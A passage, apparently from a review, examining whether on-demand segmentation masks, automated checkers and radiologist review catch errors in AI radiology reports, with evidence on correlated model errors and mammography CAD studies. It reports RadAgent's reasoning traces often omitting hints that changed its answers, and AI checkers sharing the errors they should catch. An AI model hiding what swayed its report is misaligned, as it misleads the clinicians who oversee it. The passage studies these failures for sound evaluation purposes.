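BiomedParse produced masks whether or not a tumour was present, so a mask was almost no evidence of a tumour. The filter removed many false masks but also many true ones. For bladder and cervical tumours, it left a mask more often on slices without a tumour than on slices with one, so a radiologist who took the mask as confirmation would have been treating evidence against a tumour as evidence for one.

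In a newer design, a language model writes a special marker in its reply, which triggers a second network to draw the mask. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MedVeriSeg* that such models almost always produce the marker, even when the target is absent, and attribute this to training on mostly valid requests. To test whether people or AI models could catch the false requests, they assembled 6,022 requests, half of them for something absent from the image. Medical students judged 88% of the requests correctly, students without medical training 42%, and off-the-shelf AI models between 56% and 67%.

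Tong and colleagues' own filter was 84% accurate. It measures how tightly the segmentation model's internal response clusters in one part of the image, then passes doubtful cases to another AI model. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about 22% of requests to segment targets that weren't in the image. The test is also easier than telling fluid from a thickened lining, because the absent targets came preferentially from distant parts of the body, although three clinicians replaced the most obvious ones.

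Developers can train a segmentation model to return an empty mask when a described structure is absent. In each training step, *VoxTell* gives its model descriptions of two structures that are in the scan and one that isn't, for which the correct output is an empty mask. Subramanian and colleagues' model also estimates the probability that the finding appears in each slice, and leaves the slice's mask empty if the probability is below 0.5. This estimate is closer than the mask to what a radiologist who doubts the finding wants to know. But experts had already outlined the findings on the test scans, so the model was tested on picking out the right slices, not on recognising that a reported finding is on none of them.

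They started from SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model. *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts* (2026) found that SAM 3 rarely missed the parts of an eye but had a very high false-alarm rate, especially for the iris and the white of the eye. Further training for a new kind of image can improve a model's outlines but increase its false alarms. *Steering to the Point* (2026) describes a way of adapting such models that improved the outlines of objects that were present in everyday and aerial images. In one comparison, the adapted model correctly returned an empty mask for 84.5% of absent objects, a lower share than the unadapted model. A hospital that tunes a segmentation tool on its own scans, most of which contain the target, could run into the same trade-off without noticing.

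A model prompted by a click on a suspicious spot, rather than by the name of a finding, can also outline cancer that isn't there. *Promptable segmentation with region exploration enables minimal-effort expert-level prostate cancer delineation* (2026) describes a model that grows an outline from a click. A scan counted as cancer-free if the outline stayed below a minimum size. The model's sensitivity was 0.84 and its specificity 0.48, so its outline reached that size in about half the men without cancer. Human readers in the study that supplied the scans had a specificity of 0.45, so the false outlines probably result as much from the difficulty of prostate scans as from the software.

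An agent's instructions can further bias it toward outlining something. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that outlines objects in general images. The agent may report that there is no mask only if the request and the image clearly contradict each other. An agent with similar instructions would probably outline a thickened lining as an effusion if a radiologist asked for one.

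### What the system relied on

Knowing why the system reported a finding mainly helps a clinician decide how much to trust the system on the next scan. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes plausible explanations, which fit clinical expectations, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. A clinician cannot tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful just by looking at it.

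The review mentions chest X-ray models that detect a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) by recognizing the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If one of these models reports a pneumothorax and a separate tool correctly outlines the air, the radiologist can safely sign the finding. But the radiologist can't tell from the outline that the model may miss a pneumothorax in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet.

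HoloCT's masks are more closely connected to its text because one model produces both. When Xie and colleagues cut the language model off from the fine spatial detail, its screening F1 score fell from 0.678 to 0.061, so HoloCT's answers depend on that detail. This does not show that a particular sentence came from the voxels in its mask, and the researchers acknowledge that the intervention tested the model under conditions unlike its training.

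Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more directly in *RadAgent*, in the hint experiment mentioned earlier. They took 1,000 chest CT scans and picked one abnormality at random for each. They asked for a report without a hint, then with a correct hint about that abnormality, and then with a wrong one. For example, if a scan showed no calcium in the artery walls, the wrong hint was that the user thought it did.

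They calculated two measures from the answers. Robustness is the share of originally correct answers that survive a wrong hint:

robustness = (answers correct both without a hint and with a wrong one) / (answers correct without a hint)

Faithfulness covers only the answers that changed to match a hint, whether the hint was correct or wrong:

faithfulness = (changed answers where the report or the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

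RadAgent's robustness was 83.7%, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat, the model that writes RadAgent's first draft. RadAgent's faithfulness was 37.0%, compared with 0% for CT-Chat, which had fewer places to mention a hint because it produces only a report. Another language model judged whether each output acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with a second model in 91% of the RadAgent cases they both labelled. Because of labelling errors, Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37% as an upper bound.

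Neither robustness nor faithfulness measures whether reports are correct overall. A system unaffected by any hint would have perfect robustness even if most of its reports were wrong. Its faithfulness would be undefined because no answer would have changed.

If RadAgent is right about 100 findings and then receives a wrong hint about each, it will get about 16 of them wrong. If it acknowledges wrong hints at the overall rate of 37%, the hint will appear in the trace or report for about six of these and be missing for the other ten. A mention of the hint in the trace is therefore a useful warning to a clinician, but its absence is little reassurance. Hints of this kind are common in hospitals, where the doctor who orders a scan usually names the suspected disease on the request. The experiment did not use real requests, so how strongly they sway RadAgent is unknown.

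Roschewitz and colleagues attribute RadAgent's robustness to its tools, whose results can contradict a false hint. That is plausible, but they compared two whole systems, so the training or the checklist may explain some of the robustness. The experiment also does not show how much any one tool result influenced the report. As Ye and colleagues point out, a successful tool call does not show that an agent read the result correctly. If a trace contains an effusion mask followed by the words "pleural effusion", the radiologist knows that the mask came first but not whether it affected the report. Developers could test this by replacing the mask with an empty one and checking whether RadAgent still reports the effusion.

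## When the checking tool repeats the error it should catch

The second premise of the oversight argument is that the checking tool does not repeat the first system's error. If it does, its mask will seem to confirm a false finding. The value of a mask therefore depends on how often the tool draws one for findings that the first system got wrong.

### How much a mask should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Consider only findings that the AI system has reported, some real and some false. The probability that a finding is real once a mask has appeared is

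P(real | mask) = P(mask | real) × P(real) / P(mask)

The same formula, with "false" in place of "real", gives the probability that the finding is false. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(mask) and leaves

P(real | mask) / P(false | mask) = [P(real) / P(false)] × [P(mask | real) / P(mask | false)]

The left side is the odds after the check that the finding is real, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable a mask is if the finding is real than if it is false. An empty result has its own likelihood ratio, based on how often the tool draws nothing.

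In this example with invented numbers, 80% of the effusions that an AI system reports are real, so the odds are 4 to 1. The segmentation tool draws a plausible mask for 95% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. A mask therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, and raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. An empty result has a likelihood ratio of 5/80 and lowers the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

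If the tool shares many of the first system's errors and draws a mask for 80% of the false effusions, the likelihood ratio of a mask falls to 95/80, or about 1.2.

| | Tool masks 20% of false findings | Tool masks 80% of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the finding is real before the check | 80% | 80% |
| After a plausible mask | 95% | 83% |
| After an empty result | 20% | 50% |
| Empty results per 200 false findings | 160 | 40 |

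When the second tool is prone to the same errors as the first, a mask from it should hardly change the radiologist's mind, although it may look just as convincing. An empty result is more informative. It lowers the probability that the finding is real from 80% to 50%, which is a good reason to look again.

Statisticians describe the ideal as conditional independence. Two systems are conditionally independent if, once the truth is known, the answer of one gives no further information about the answer of the other. For scans without an effusion, this means

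P(mask | no effusion, effusion reported) = P(mask | no effusion)

Agreement between two systems is a problem when both are wrong on the same scans. Frequent agreement is not a sign of this, because two accurate systems will agree on most scans by both being right.

A tool's published accuracy can hide this, because developers usually test a tool on a general collection of scans, not on the ones that another system got wrong. Suppose 10,000 scans show no effusion, and the first system falsely reports an effusion in 200 of them. The tool draws a mask on 160 of those 200 and on only 98 of the other 9,800. That is 258 false alarms in 10,000 scans, or a specificity of 97.4%. A radiologist who relied on that figure would calculate that a mask raises the probability of an effusion from 80% to 99%, when the correct figure is still 83%.

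### Where shared errors come from

Models that learn from the same scans and reports can learn the same mistakes. If the radiologists at one hospital tended to describe thickened pleura as a small effusion, any model trained on their reports would probably do the same. Models often share training data because there are few large public collections. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) lists three models whose developers all report training on the same set of chest X-rays from one Boston hospital.

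Two models can also share an image encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model to use. If an encoder produces nearly the same numbers for fluid and for collapsed lung, any model built on it will have trouble telling them apart. A model's name may not reveal which encoder it uses. LLaVA-Med, a medical chat model, has the same encoder weights as CLIP, which was trained on ordinary photographs. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) describes an audit that counts how often segmentation models built on a shared encoder fail on the same case.

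Even two models with nothing else in common analyze the same scan. If the patient breathed during the scan, the blurring at the base of the lung may cause errors in both.

Finally, the request itself can carry the error, as when a text-driven model outlines an effusion simply because the radiologist asked for one.

### Which RadAgent tools are independent of its draft

RadAgent uses CT-Chat to write its first draft and to answer questions about the whole scan. Its abnormality classifier is a version of another model, CT-CLIP. In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) describe training CT-CLIP to match chest CT scans with their reports, using 25,692 scans from a single centre. They then built CT-Chat by attaching CT-CLIP's image encoder to a language model and training the combined model on 2.7 million questions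 and answers derived from the same collection.

| RadAgent tool | Model behind it | What it shares with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the whole scan | CT-Chat | The entire model |
| Probabilities of 18 abnormalities | CT-CLIP | Image encoder design and training scans |
| Questions about single slices | Gemma 3, a general-purpose model | No known model or medical training data |
| Masks of organs and effusions | TotalSegmentator | No known model or training data |
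| Slice selection and windowing | None | Only the scan |

This matters because RadAgent is instructed to settle contradictions by majority. If the draft, a further answer from CT-Chat and the classifier all indicate an effusion, they can outvote both an empty mask and a negative answer from Gemma 3. Those three votes come from closely related models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models. They can still disagree, as the earlier trace showed when the classifier contradicted the draft about lung nodules.

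The effusion mask that a radiologist might request is less likely to repeat CT-Chat's error. TotalSegmentator uses nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network, and its main model learned from its own curated set of more than a thousand scans, according to the review *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*. The effusion model has its own training data and receives only the scan. It learned from outlines, whereas CT-Chat learned from report text. Of the four sources of shared error, only the scan itself clearly remains.

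The effusion tool and CT-Chat have separate origins, which makes it plausible that their errors are independent but doesn't establish it. Collapsed lung is hard to tell from fluid however a model was trained, so both could make the same mistake. Roschewitz and colleagues did not report how often the effusion tool draws a mask on scans where CT-Chat wrongly reports an effusion. They could measure this without recruiting clinicians, by running the tool on CT-Chat's false positives in their test set.

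### How often medical models fail together

Researchers have measured shared errors in other combinations of models. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) reports a test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on CT slices containing lung nodules. Four of the models all missed the nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. When asked which lobe the nodule was in, all four were wrong in 23.3% of cases, compared with an expected 10.9%.

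The expected figure of 38.4% implies that a typical model missed nearly four nodules in five without visual prompts on the image. The prompts reduced joint misses, in which the models missed the same nodule, to between 3% and 5%. These misses were still 3.7 to 15.7 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently.

*ClinEdge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven AI systems given 32 deliberately difficult cases from real patients. In 11 of the cases, all seven failed. On average, any two systems had the same result, pass or fail, in 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The difference is modest, but when the systems failed, they often made the same mistake. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of them picked the same wrong option. The paper concludes that asking a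 second vendor is "not really a second opinion" in such cases.

Larger studies of language models suggest which pairs are more likely to share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, at least about double the baseline. Agreement was higher if the models had the same developer or underlying architecture, and also if both were accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found fewer shared errors on average between models from different families, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular pair. A hospital that buys its checking tool from a different company than its imaging AI improves its chances of avoiding shared errors, but it would have to test the two products together to know whether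 they make the same mistakes.

There is also some evidence that a checking model might not repeat the first model's error. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 public image models by finding, for each chest X-ray, the ten other X-rays that each model treated as most similar. Any two models shared, on average, fewer than one of the ten. The most similar pairs of models had the same training recipe or starting weights. Models that organise images so differently might well make different mistakes.

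However, the experiment measured similarity between images, not errors. The researchers also found that after a simple linear conversion, a classifier built for one model worked on another and kept 98.7% of its original discrimination score. The models therefore seem to hold much the same diagnostic information in different arrangements, and they could still be wrong about the same patients.

None of these measurements covers a report-writing model together with the segmentation tool that checks it. They show that it is unsafe to assume the two systems' errors are completely independent, but a radiologist can't use them to determine whether a particular tool is closer to the 20% or the 80% in the example.

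### Automatic checks that inherit the error

Some developers have automated the checking. These systems show that a check can also lose its independence through its design.

*An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (Mansour, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case, a liver CT agent. Software measures each lesion's mask, a language model writes the report, and a checker confirms that every number in the report matches a measurement. The checker catches invented numbers but can't catch a false lesion, because the measurements come from the mask. A report that gave the measured size of a false lesion would pass. On 51 scans, 31% of the lesions marked by the segmentation tool didn't match a real one.

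*MISeg-Agent* has the same weakness in a more elaborate form. A diagnosis model estimates where an initial organ mask omits tissue or includes too much, and the system turns these estimates into suggested correction points. A second model redraws the mask for each point, and an automatic screen checks the result. For a point meant to add tissue, one test is whether the added area lies where the diagnosis model predicted missing tissue. If that prediction is wrong, a correction that follows it can still pass this test. The paper acknowledges that the checks can inherit the diagnosis model's errors and are not independent evidence that the anatomy is right.

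The developers measured what happens when nobody reviews the suggestions. Across 120 scans, the average Dice score changed as follows.

| Treatment of the original mask | Average points per scan | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0 | 0.927 |
| Redrawn without any points | 0 | 0.879 |
| Redrawn with every suggested point | 18.6 | 0.701 |
| Redrawn with a few unscreened points | 1.7 | 0.870 |
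| Redrawn with the same number of screened points | 1.7 | 0.892 |

Screening selected better points, but the masks were best when the system did not change them. Some of the drop in score came from the redrawing model, which lowered it even without any points.

The results were better when people made the decisions. Three participants each corrected all 120 scans using a fuller version of the screen, and every change needed their approval. Their final masks averaged 0.943. With the same starting masks and the same number of points, people reached 0.938 with the system's help and 0.898 without it. They rejected 945 proposed changes and accepted 461, so much of the benefit may have come from the rejections.

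The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and an undergraduate with little experience with medical images. The undergraduate accepted suggestions in 55% of decisions, compared with 28% and 19% for the other two, and produced the least accurate masks. Three people are too few to show that inexperience was the cause.

One way to keep a check independent is to withhold the first answer from the checker. *SERA* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes an agent that looks for errors in organ masks. When a finding is doubtful, a separate call to a language model, the verifier, reviews the images and measurements without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion or reasons, so it doesn't know what it is supposed to find. But the reviewer and the verifier use the same underlying model, so they may misread an image in the same way.

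SERA's precision was 76.0% and its recall 74.2%, so about a quarter of the slices it flagged contained no error, and it missed about a quarter of the slices with errors. Its F1 score was 75.1%, compared with 69.5% for the best competing method, and ranged from 61.0% for the pancreas on MRI to 85.7% for the spleen on CT. Without the verification stage, the overall F1 score fell to 69.7%. That stage also redraws the boxes around suspected errors, so the drop can't be attributed to the second opinion alone. When An and colleagues compared language models, they always changed the reviewer and the verifier together, so the comparison doesn't show whether a different model would make a better verifier. They also note that if two segmentation models make the same error, their masks still overlap closely, so comparing them can miss it.

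Checking with a different model does not solve the problem if both models read the same misleading evidence. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested this with text records, not images. They wrote 48 synthetic scenarios in which an agent had to document a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting or update a follow-up recommendation. For 43 of them, they also made a version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. They ran six agents on every version under three levels of checking.

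With only basic permissions, agents made a high-severity error in 19.4% of attempts. Fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding a language model as a checker reduced it to 13.2%. The rules worked well on errors with a definite form. In one attempt, an agent summarizing a CT scan included a pleural effusion from the previous day's chest X-ray, and a rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. No rule could determine which of two plausible documents was clinically right.

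The language-model checker could read the same documents as the agent, including the misleading one. Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the attempts with a misleading document ended in a high-severity error. Only 32% of the blocked actions would have been violations. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, and it did no better. For one of those agents, the larger model replaced a copy of the agent itself, so switching to a different model brought no clear gain. All six agents failed in the same three scenarios when they had only basic permissions. If their errors were unrelated, fewer than one such scenario would be expected at these error rates.

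### The radiologist as the independent check

A defender of on-demand checks can reply that the independent evidence is meant to come from the radiologist's own look at the unmarked image, and that the mask only shows where to look. On this view, a segmentation tool that shares the report's error does little harm, because it leads the radiologist to whatever both systems mistook for fluid.

A clinician's own reading of the images is the best answer to shared errors, and some evidence supports it. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiologists answering questions about chest X-rays agreed with one another more than they agreed with AI models. Agreement between models and radiologists, corrected for chance, was typically 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though some models were about as accurate as the radiologists. Readers with similar accuracy and only moderate agreement must be getting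 different cases wrong, so a radiologist can catch some of a model's errors.

The check is only partly independent of the AI system. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that clinicians and models may both fail on ambiguous or unusual cases, and cites breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. An effusion that the AI system misreported is more likely than most to be confusing.

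In the earlier example, once the tool that shares the first system's errors has drawn a mask, the odds of a real effusion are 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. Suppose a radiologist who studies the unmarked slices accepts 90% of real effusions and 20% of false ones. The radiologist's acceptance then multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to 96%. If the mask sways the radiologist into accepting 60% of false effusions, while still accepting 90% of real ones, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 88%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that the value of the radiologist's answer depends on judging the image rather than the outline.

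To catch an error that the tool repeats, the radiologist has to be able to remove the overlay, set a suitable window and scroll beyond the slices that the tool selected. The radiologist also needs the skill to tell fluid from findings that look like it without help. A doctor who requests a mask because the unmarked scan is too hard to interpret cannot check the finding independently, and neither can one who looks only at the coloured area.

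Even a skilled reader with the full scan cannot resolve some errors. If breathing has blurred the base of the lung, the radiologist may recognise the blurring and distrust both systems but still be unable to tell whether there is fluid underneath. Independent evidence then has to come from another source, such as an earlier scan or an ultrasound.

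## Help on request compared with help that is always shown

The third premise of the oversight argument is that asking for help keeps the clinician's own judgement active. A direct test would compare clinicians' decisions when the same AI help is given on request and when it is shown automatically. The closest experiments are from breast screening. They used mammograms (breast X-rays) and software that marks suspicious spots, not a written report on a CT scan, and the most relevant ones are more than ten years old.

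### Clicking on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software was originally used to check for findings that radiologists had overlooked. A radiologist read the mammogram first, then switched on the software's marks, or prompts. But radiologists also miss cancers that they have noticed and judged harmless. Prompts did little to prevent these errors, probably because the software marked so many harmless spots that radiologists could easily dismiss its marks.

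Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tried hiding the software's marks until a reader clicked on a spot they wondered about. If the software had marked that spot, its outline appeared with a malignancy score, coloured from yellow for low to red for high. Readers could not display all the marks at once. The researchers allowed about two false marks per image on normal mammograms, around four times a typical rate for prompts, because they expected many of these to stay hidden.

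Nine people read 120 cases, once with the clickable marks and once without. Four were screening radiologists, and five were non-radiologists who could read mammograms. Forty of the cases contained a cancer, and radiologists had missed all 40 at the original screening.

Readers scored each suspicious spot from 0 to 100. From these scores, the researchers worked out *S*(*f*), the share of cancers that a reader had located correctly at the cut-off where a fraction *f* of the cancer-free cases were false alarms. They averaged it over false-alarm rates up to 10%, since screening programmes usually stay below that:

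mean sensitivity = (1/0.1) × ∫ *S*(*f*) d*f*, from *f* = 0 to *f* = 0.1

Nobody can raise this figure just by calling more spots suspicious, so a rise means better discrimination.

| Readers | No marks | Marks on request | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain from 25.1% to 34.8% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists fell from 30.2% to 25.7%.

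The last column, which bears on the third premise, shows the results of a formula that took a weighted average of the reader's and the software's scores for each spot. Three of the four radiologists would have done better with the formula than they did by clicking. The differences are small, and across all nine readers the gap between clicking and the formula could be due to chance. But the formula doesn't require the reader to think any further about the mammogram. If it helps radiologists as much as clicking does, their improvement may have come entirely from the software's information rather than from the act of asking for it.

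Clicking added very little time. Readers took an average of 84.7 seconds per case without the marks and 85.9 seconds with them. The radiologists among them took about three seconds longer with the marks.

Showing marks only on request also filtered the software's output, because readers saw a mark only if they were suspicious of that spot and clicked on it. The software had made 587 marks across the 120 cases, 41 on cancers and 546 false. The average reader clicked on 81% of the marks on cancers and 50% of the false ones, so marks on cancers made up 7% of all the marks but 11% of those the reader saw.

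Clicking on a cancer didn't guarantee that a reader would report it. Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns in an Interactive CAD*, analyzed the click logs of seven readers, probably from an early stage of the same experiment. The readers clicked on 80.8% of the cancers and reported 68.8%. So for at least 12 cancers in every 100, a reader clicked on the right place and then decided not to report it.

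### Requests compared with prompts

Samulski and colleagues compared marks on request with no marks. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) also compared marks on request with prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 digital mammography studies twice. Screening had detected a mass in 63 of the studies, missed a cancer in 17 and raised a false alarm in 20. The other 100 were normal. In one session the readers requested marks by clicking. In the other they recorded their findings unaided, then again with the prompts switched on.

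The outcome measure was similar to the earlier one but covered false-alarm rates up to 20%, and a perfect reader would score 1. Readers averaged 0.57 both unaided and with prompts, and 0.62 with clickable marks. The reported P value of 0.009 compares clickable marks with unaided reading, not with prompts. Yee's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports a simpler count, in which readers detected 67 of the 80 cancers with prompts and 73 with clickable marks.

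This is the best evidence that help on request can beat help that is always shown, but the two sessions also differed in two other ways, either of which could account for the result. A click brought up a suspicion score along with the outline, whereas a prompt was only an outline. Readers also had the clickable marks while they were still deciding, but saw the prompts only after they had recorded an answer.

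Hupse and colleagues had two explanations of their own. One was that readers with clickable marks saw fewer false marks, because most radiologists clicked only on the few places that interested them. The other was that a score that conflicted with a reader's impression made the reader look more carefully. This explanation is close to the third premise, but it is a guess, because the experiment did not measure what readers were thinking.

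More experienced readers did better unaided and gained little or nothing from clicking, according to Health Imaging's *Asking for help*. The radiologists in the 2010 experiment also gained less than the non-radiologists. This is a problem for the oversight argument, because the person who signs a radiology report is usually an experienced reader.

An older pilot study was closer to on-demand segmentation, because the software outlined a mass when the reader clicked. In *Evaluation of an interactive computer-aided diagnosis (ICAD) system for mammography* (Zheng, Abrams and colleagues, 2007), five radiologists read 32 examinations in three steps. They first rated suspicious masses unaided, then saw ordinary CAD marks, and finally had to query at least one region. For each query, the software also calculated a score and displayed the six most similar masses from a reference collection.

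After seeing the ordinary marks, the radiologists added five regions to their original 271 but changed none of their earlier ratings. After the queries, they changed 28 ratings. Yet their accuracy did not detectably change, either in finding masses or in telling malignant ones from benign ones. Zheng and colleagues suggested that the system could increase radiologists' confidence. Five readers and 32 examinations are too few to rule out a real benefit, but a critic of on-demand checks would expect them to increase confidence without measurably improving judgement.

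### When people can choose not to ask

Help on request is useful only if someone asks for it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with young adults who had no experience of mammograms. Each saw 1,000 images per condition, including 100 normal mammograms onto which Kunar had pasted a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal images had a false box.

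In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In another, participants answered first and could then ask to see the box and answer again. They asked on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. Participants missed more cancers with boxes on request than with automatic boxes (32% vs. 26%), but had a lower false-alarm rate (17% vs. 30%).

The false-alarm rate was lower with on-request help mostly because participants often didn't ask to see the box. When they did ask and the box was false, they raised more false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically. Selection could explain part of this increase, since people presumably ask about images they find hard, but the result does not suggest that people are more critical of evidence they have requested.

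In a second experiment, participants answered first and then always saw the box, instead of choosing whether to see it. They missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the box appeared with the image, and their false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. However, when the box was in the right place, they missed more cancers with the delayed box (11%) than with the immediate one (6%), perhaps because some stuck to their first answer.

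Kunar recommends this design, in which the marks always appear after a first answer, for clinical use. The case for it is weaker than the drop in missed cancers suggests, because the standard measure of discrimination showed no overall difference between the designs in either experiment, which Kunar calls puzzling. Participants also took only half a second over their second answer, compared with about 1.3 seconds over their first, so they can't have searched the image again with any care.

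Laboratory participants who have no patients and must search a thousand images have little reason to ask for help. Kunar notes that participants earned points for good searches in an earlier laboratory study by Drew and colleagues, which found benefits from marks shown on request. Radiologists have stronger motives than points, but they also have less time.

### Answering before the AI system does

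With clickable marks, the reader looks at the image first and then asks for help. Experiments on reading order test the effect of looking first without the reader requesting help.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI system supplied a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score for every finding. One group saw this output together with the X-ray. The other recorded provisional answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The researchers chose X-rays on which experts had tended to disagree, and took the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the correct answer.

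Participants who answered first agreed with the AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong. This fits anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by information seen early. The AI system was more accurate than the participants, so being swayed by it helped the other group, but only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

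An invented example shows when it helps for readers to answer before seeing the AI output. Suppose readers' own impressions differ from the AI system's answers on 100 yes-or-no findings. Readers who see the AI output at once follow it in 70 of these cases, and those who answer first follow it in 30, regardless of whether it is right.

| AI system is right in | Correct answers, AI output shown at once | Correct answers, reader answers first |
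|---|---|---|
| 60 of the 100 | 54 | 46 |
| 40 of the 100 | 46 | 54 |

Having readers answer before they see the AI's answer works better only if the reader is usually right when they disagree with the AI. It makes readers more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Oversight needs that ability, which would show up as readers following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

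Radiologists who form their own answer first can also hold to it too firmly. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had committed to an answer rarely changed it when the AI system gave a different one, and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion on the discrepancy. They also rated the AI system as less useful. The radiologists in Zheng and colleagues' pilot were similarly reluctant to revise their answers. However, recording a provisional answer did not make the task take longer.

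Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an automated answer. A system can require users to give their own answer first, make them wait for the AI output, or show it only on request, so an on-demand check is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that such designs reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took extra time.

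The evidence on asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is less consistent. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy, and Fogliato's group detected no difference in an earlier experiment. The participants in all three experiments were laypeople. In medical imaging, Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* describes an ultrasound experiment in which the effect of AI advice depended on whether clinicians saw it with the case or after an unaided reading.

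People may also look less carefully when they know that help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected CAD marks to appear later covered less of the image in their first search than readers who expected none. With on-demand checks, a radiologist who knows they can request an outline may likewise look less carefully without it, and then not request it.

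### Newer systems that combine both kinds of help

The software in the Dutch experiments predates deep learning, the technique behind current imaging AI. At least one modern product, Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, kept the clickable marks. In an early version of Transpara, clicking on part of a mammogram showed a suspicion score from 1 to 100 if the system had detected something there. But the system also offered ordinary markers, and it always displayed a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination.

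Fourteen American radiologists read 240 mammography examinations with and without this version. The chance that they would rate a random examination with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without it rose from 87% to 89%. They detected 86% of the cancers with the system and 83% without it, and reading time hardly changed. These results support AI help in general, but they can't show whether clicking helped, because every radiologist with access to the clickable scores was also shown the overall score.

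Later studies of Transpara have the same limitation. Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time in breast*, found that radiologists reading tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, became more accurate and faster with Transpara, which marked the most suspicious findings and gave each a score. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a screening programme in which radiologists viewed the AI findings while they read. The evidence for this product increasingly concerns help that is on the screen from the start.

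### Who chooses the target

Even a perfect mammography experiment would be incomplete evidence about on-demand checks of AI reports, because the mammography reader first suspected a location and then requested the software's assessment of it. In an on-demand check, the AI system first reports a finding, and the radiologist then asks to see it.

| Form of help | Who picks the place | What the reader has done before seeing AI output |
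|---|---|---|
| Prompts on a mammogram | The software | Read the whole image |
| Clickable marks on a mammogram | The reader | Found a suspicious spot |
| AI output shown with the image | The software | Nothing |
| Outline requested from an AI report | The AI system, with the reader choosing among its findings | Read the report, and perhaps the scan |

When readers had to click to see the software's marks, half of its false marks stayed hidden. But a report already includes every false finding in its text, so a radiologist who asks for an outline is looking more closely at a place that the AI system chose.

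The reply also means something different. A score on a mammogram was the software's first assessment of a spot that the reader had found independently, so it could contradict the reader. Software can be useful in that role even when nobody considers its output. In *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, van Zelst, Tan and colleagues (2019) took the findings that eight radiologists had reported on 120 ultrasound examinations and retrospectively removed every one that the software hadn't marked within 10 millimetres.

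This removed 43% of the findings that the radiologists had considered at least possibly suspicious, and it improved discrimination at low false-alarm rates, although not over the full range. Of the removed findings, 85.5% were not cancer. The other 14.5% were cancers, some of which the software had missed. It had marked others, but its mark did not match the radiologist's, either because the tumour was so large that the two marks were too far apart or because the radiologist had marked the same tumour in a different part of the scan. A radiologist looking at the images might have kept those findings, but no radiologist saw the software's output in this experiment.

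The AI system has already reported the effusion, so an outline of it is not a first word in this sense. The outline can add information only to the extent that the segmentation tool makes different errors from the AI system. The outline also can't conflict with the radiologist's impression, as Hupse and colleagues thought the scores did, if the radiologist hasn't formed one.

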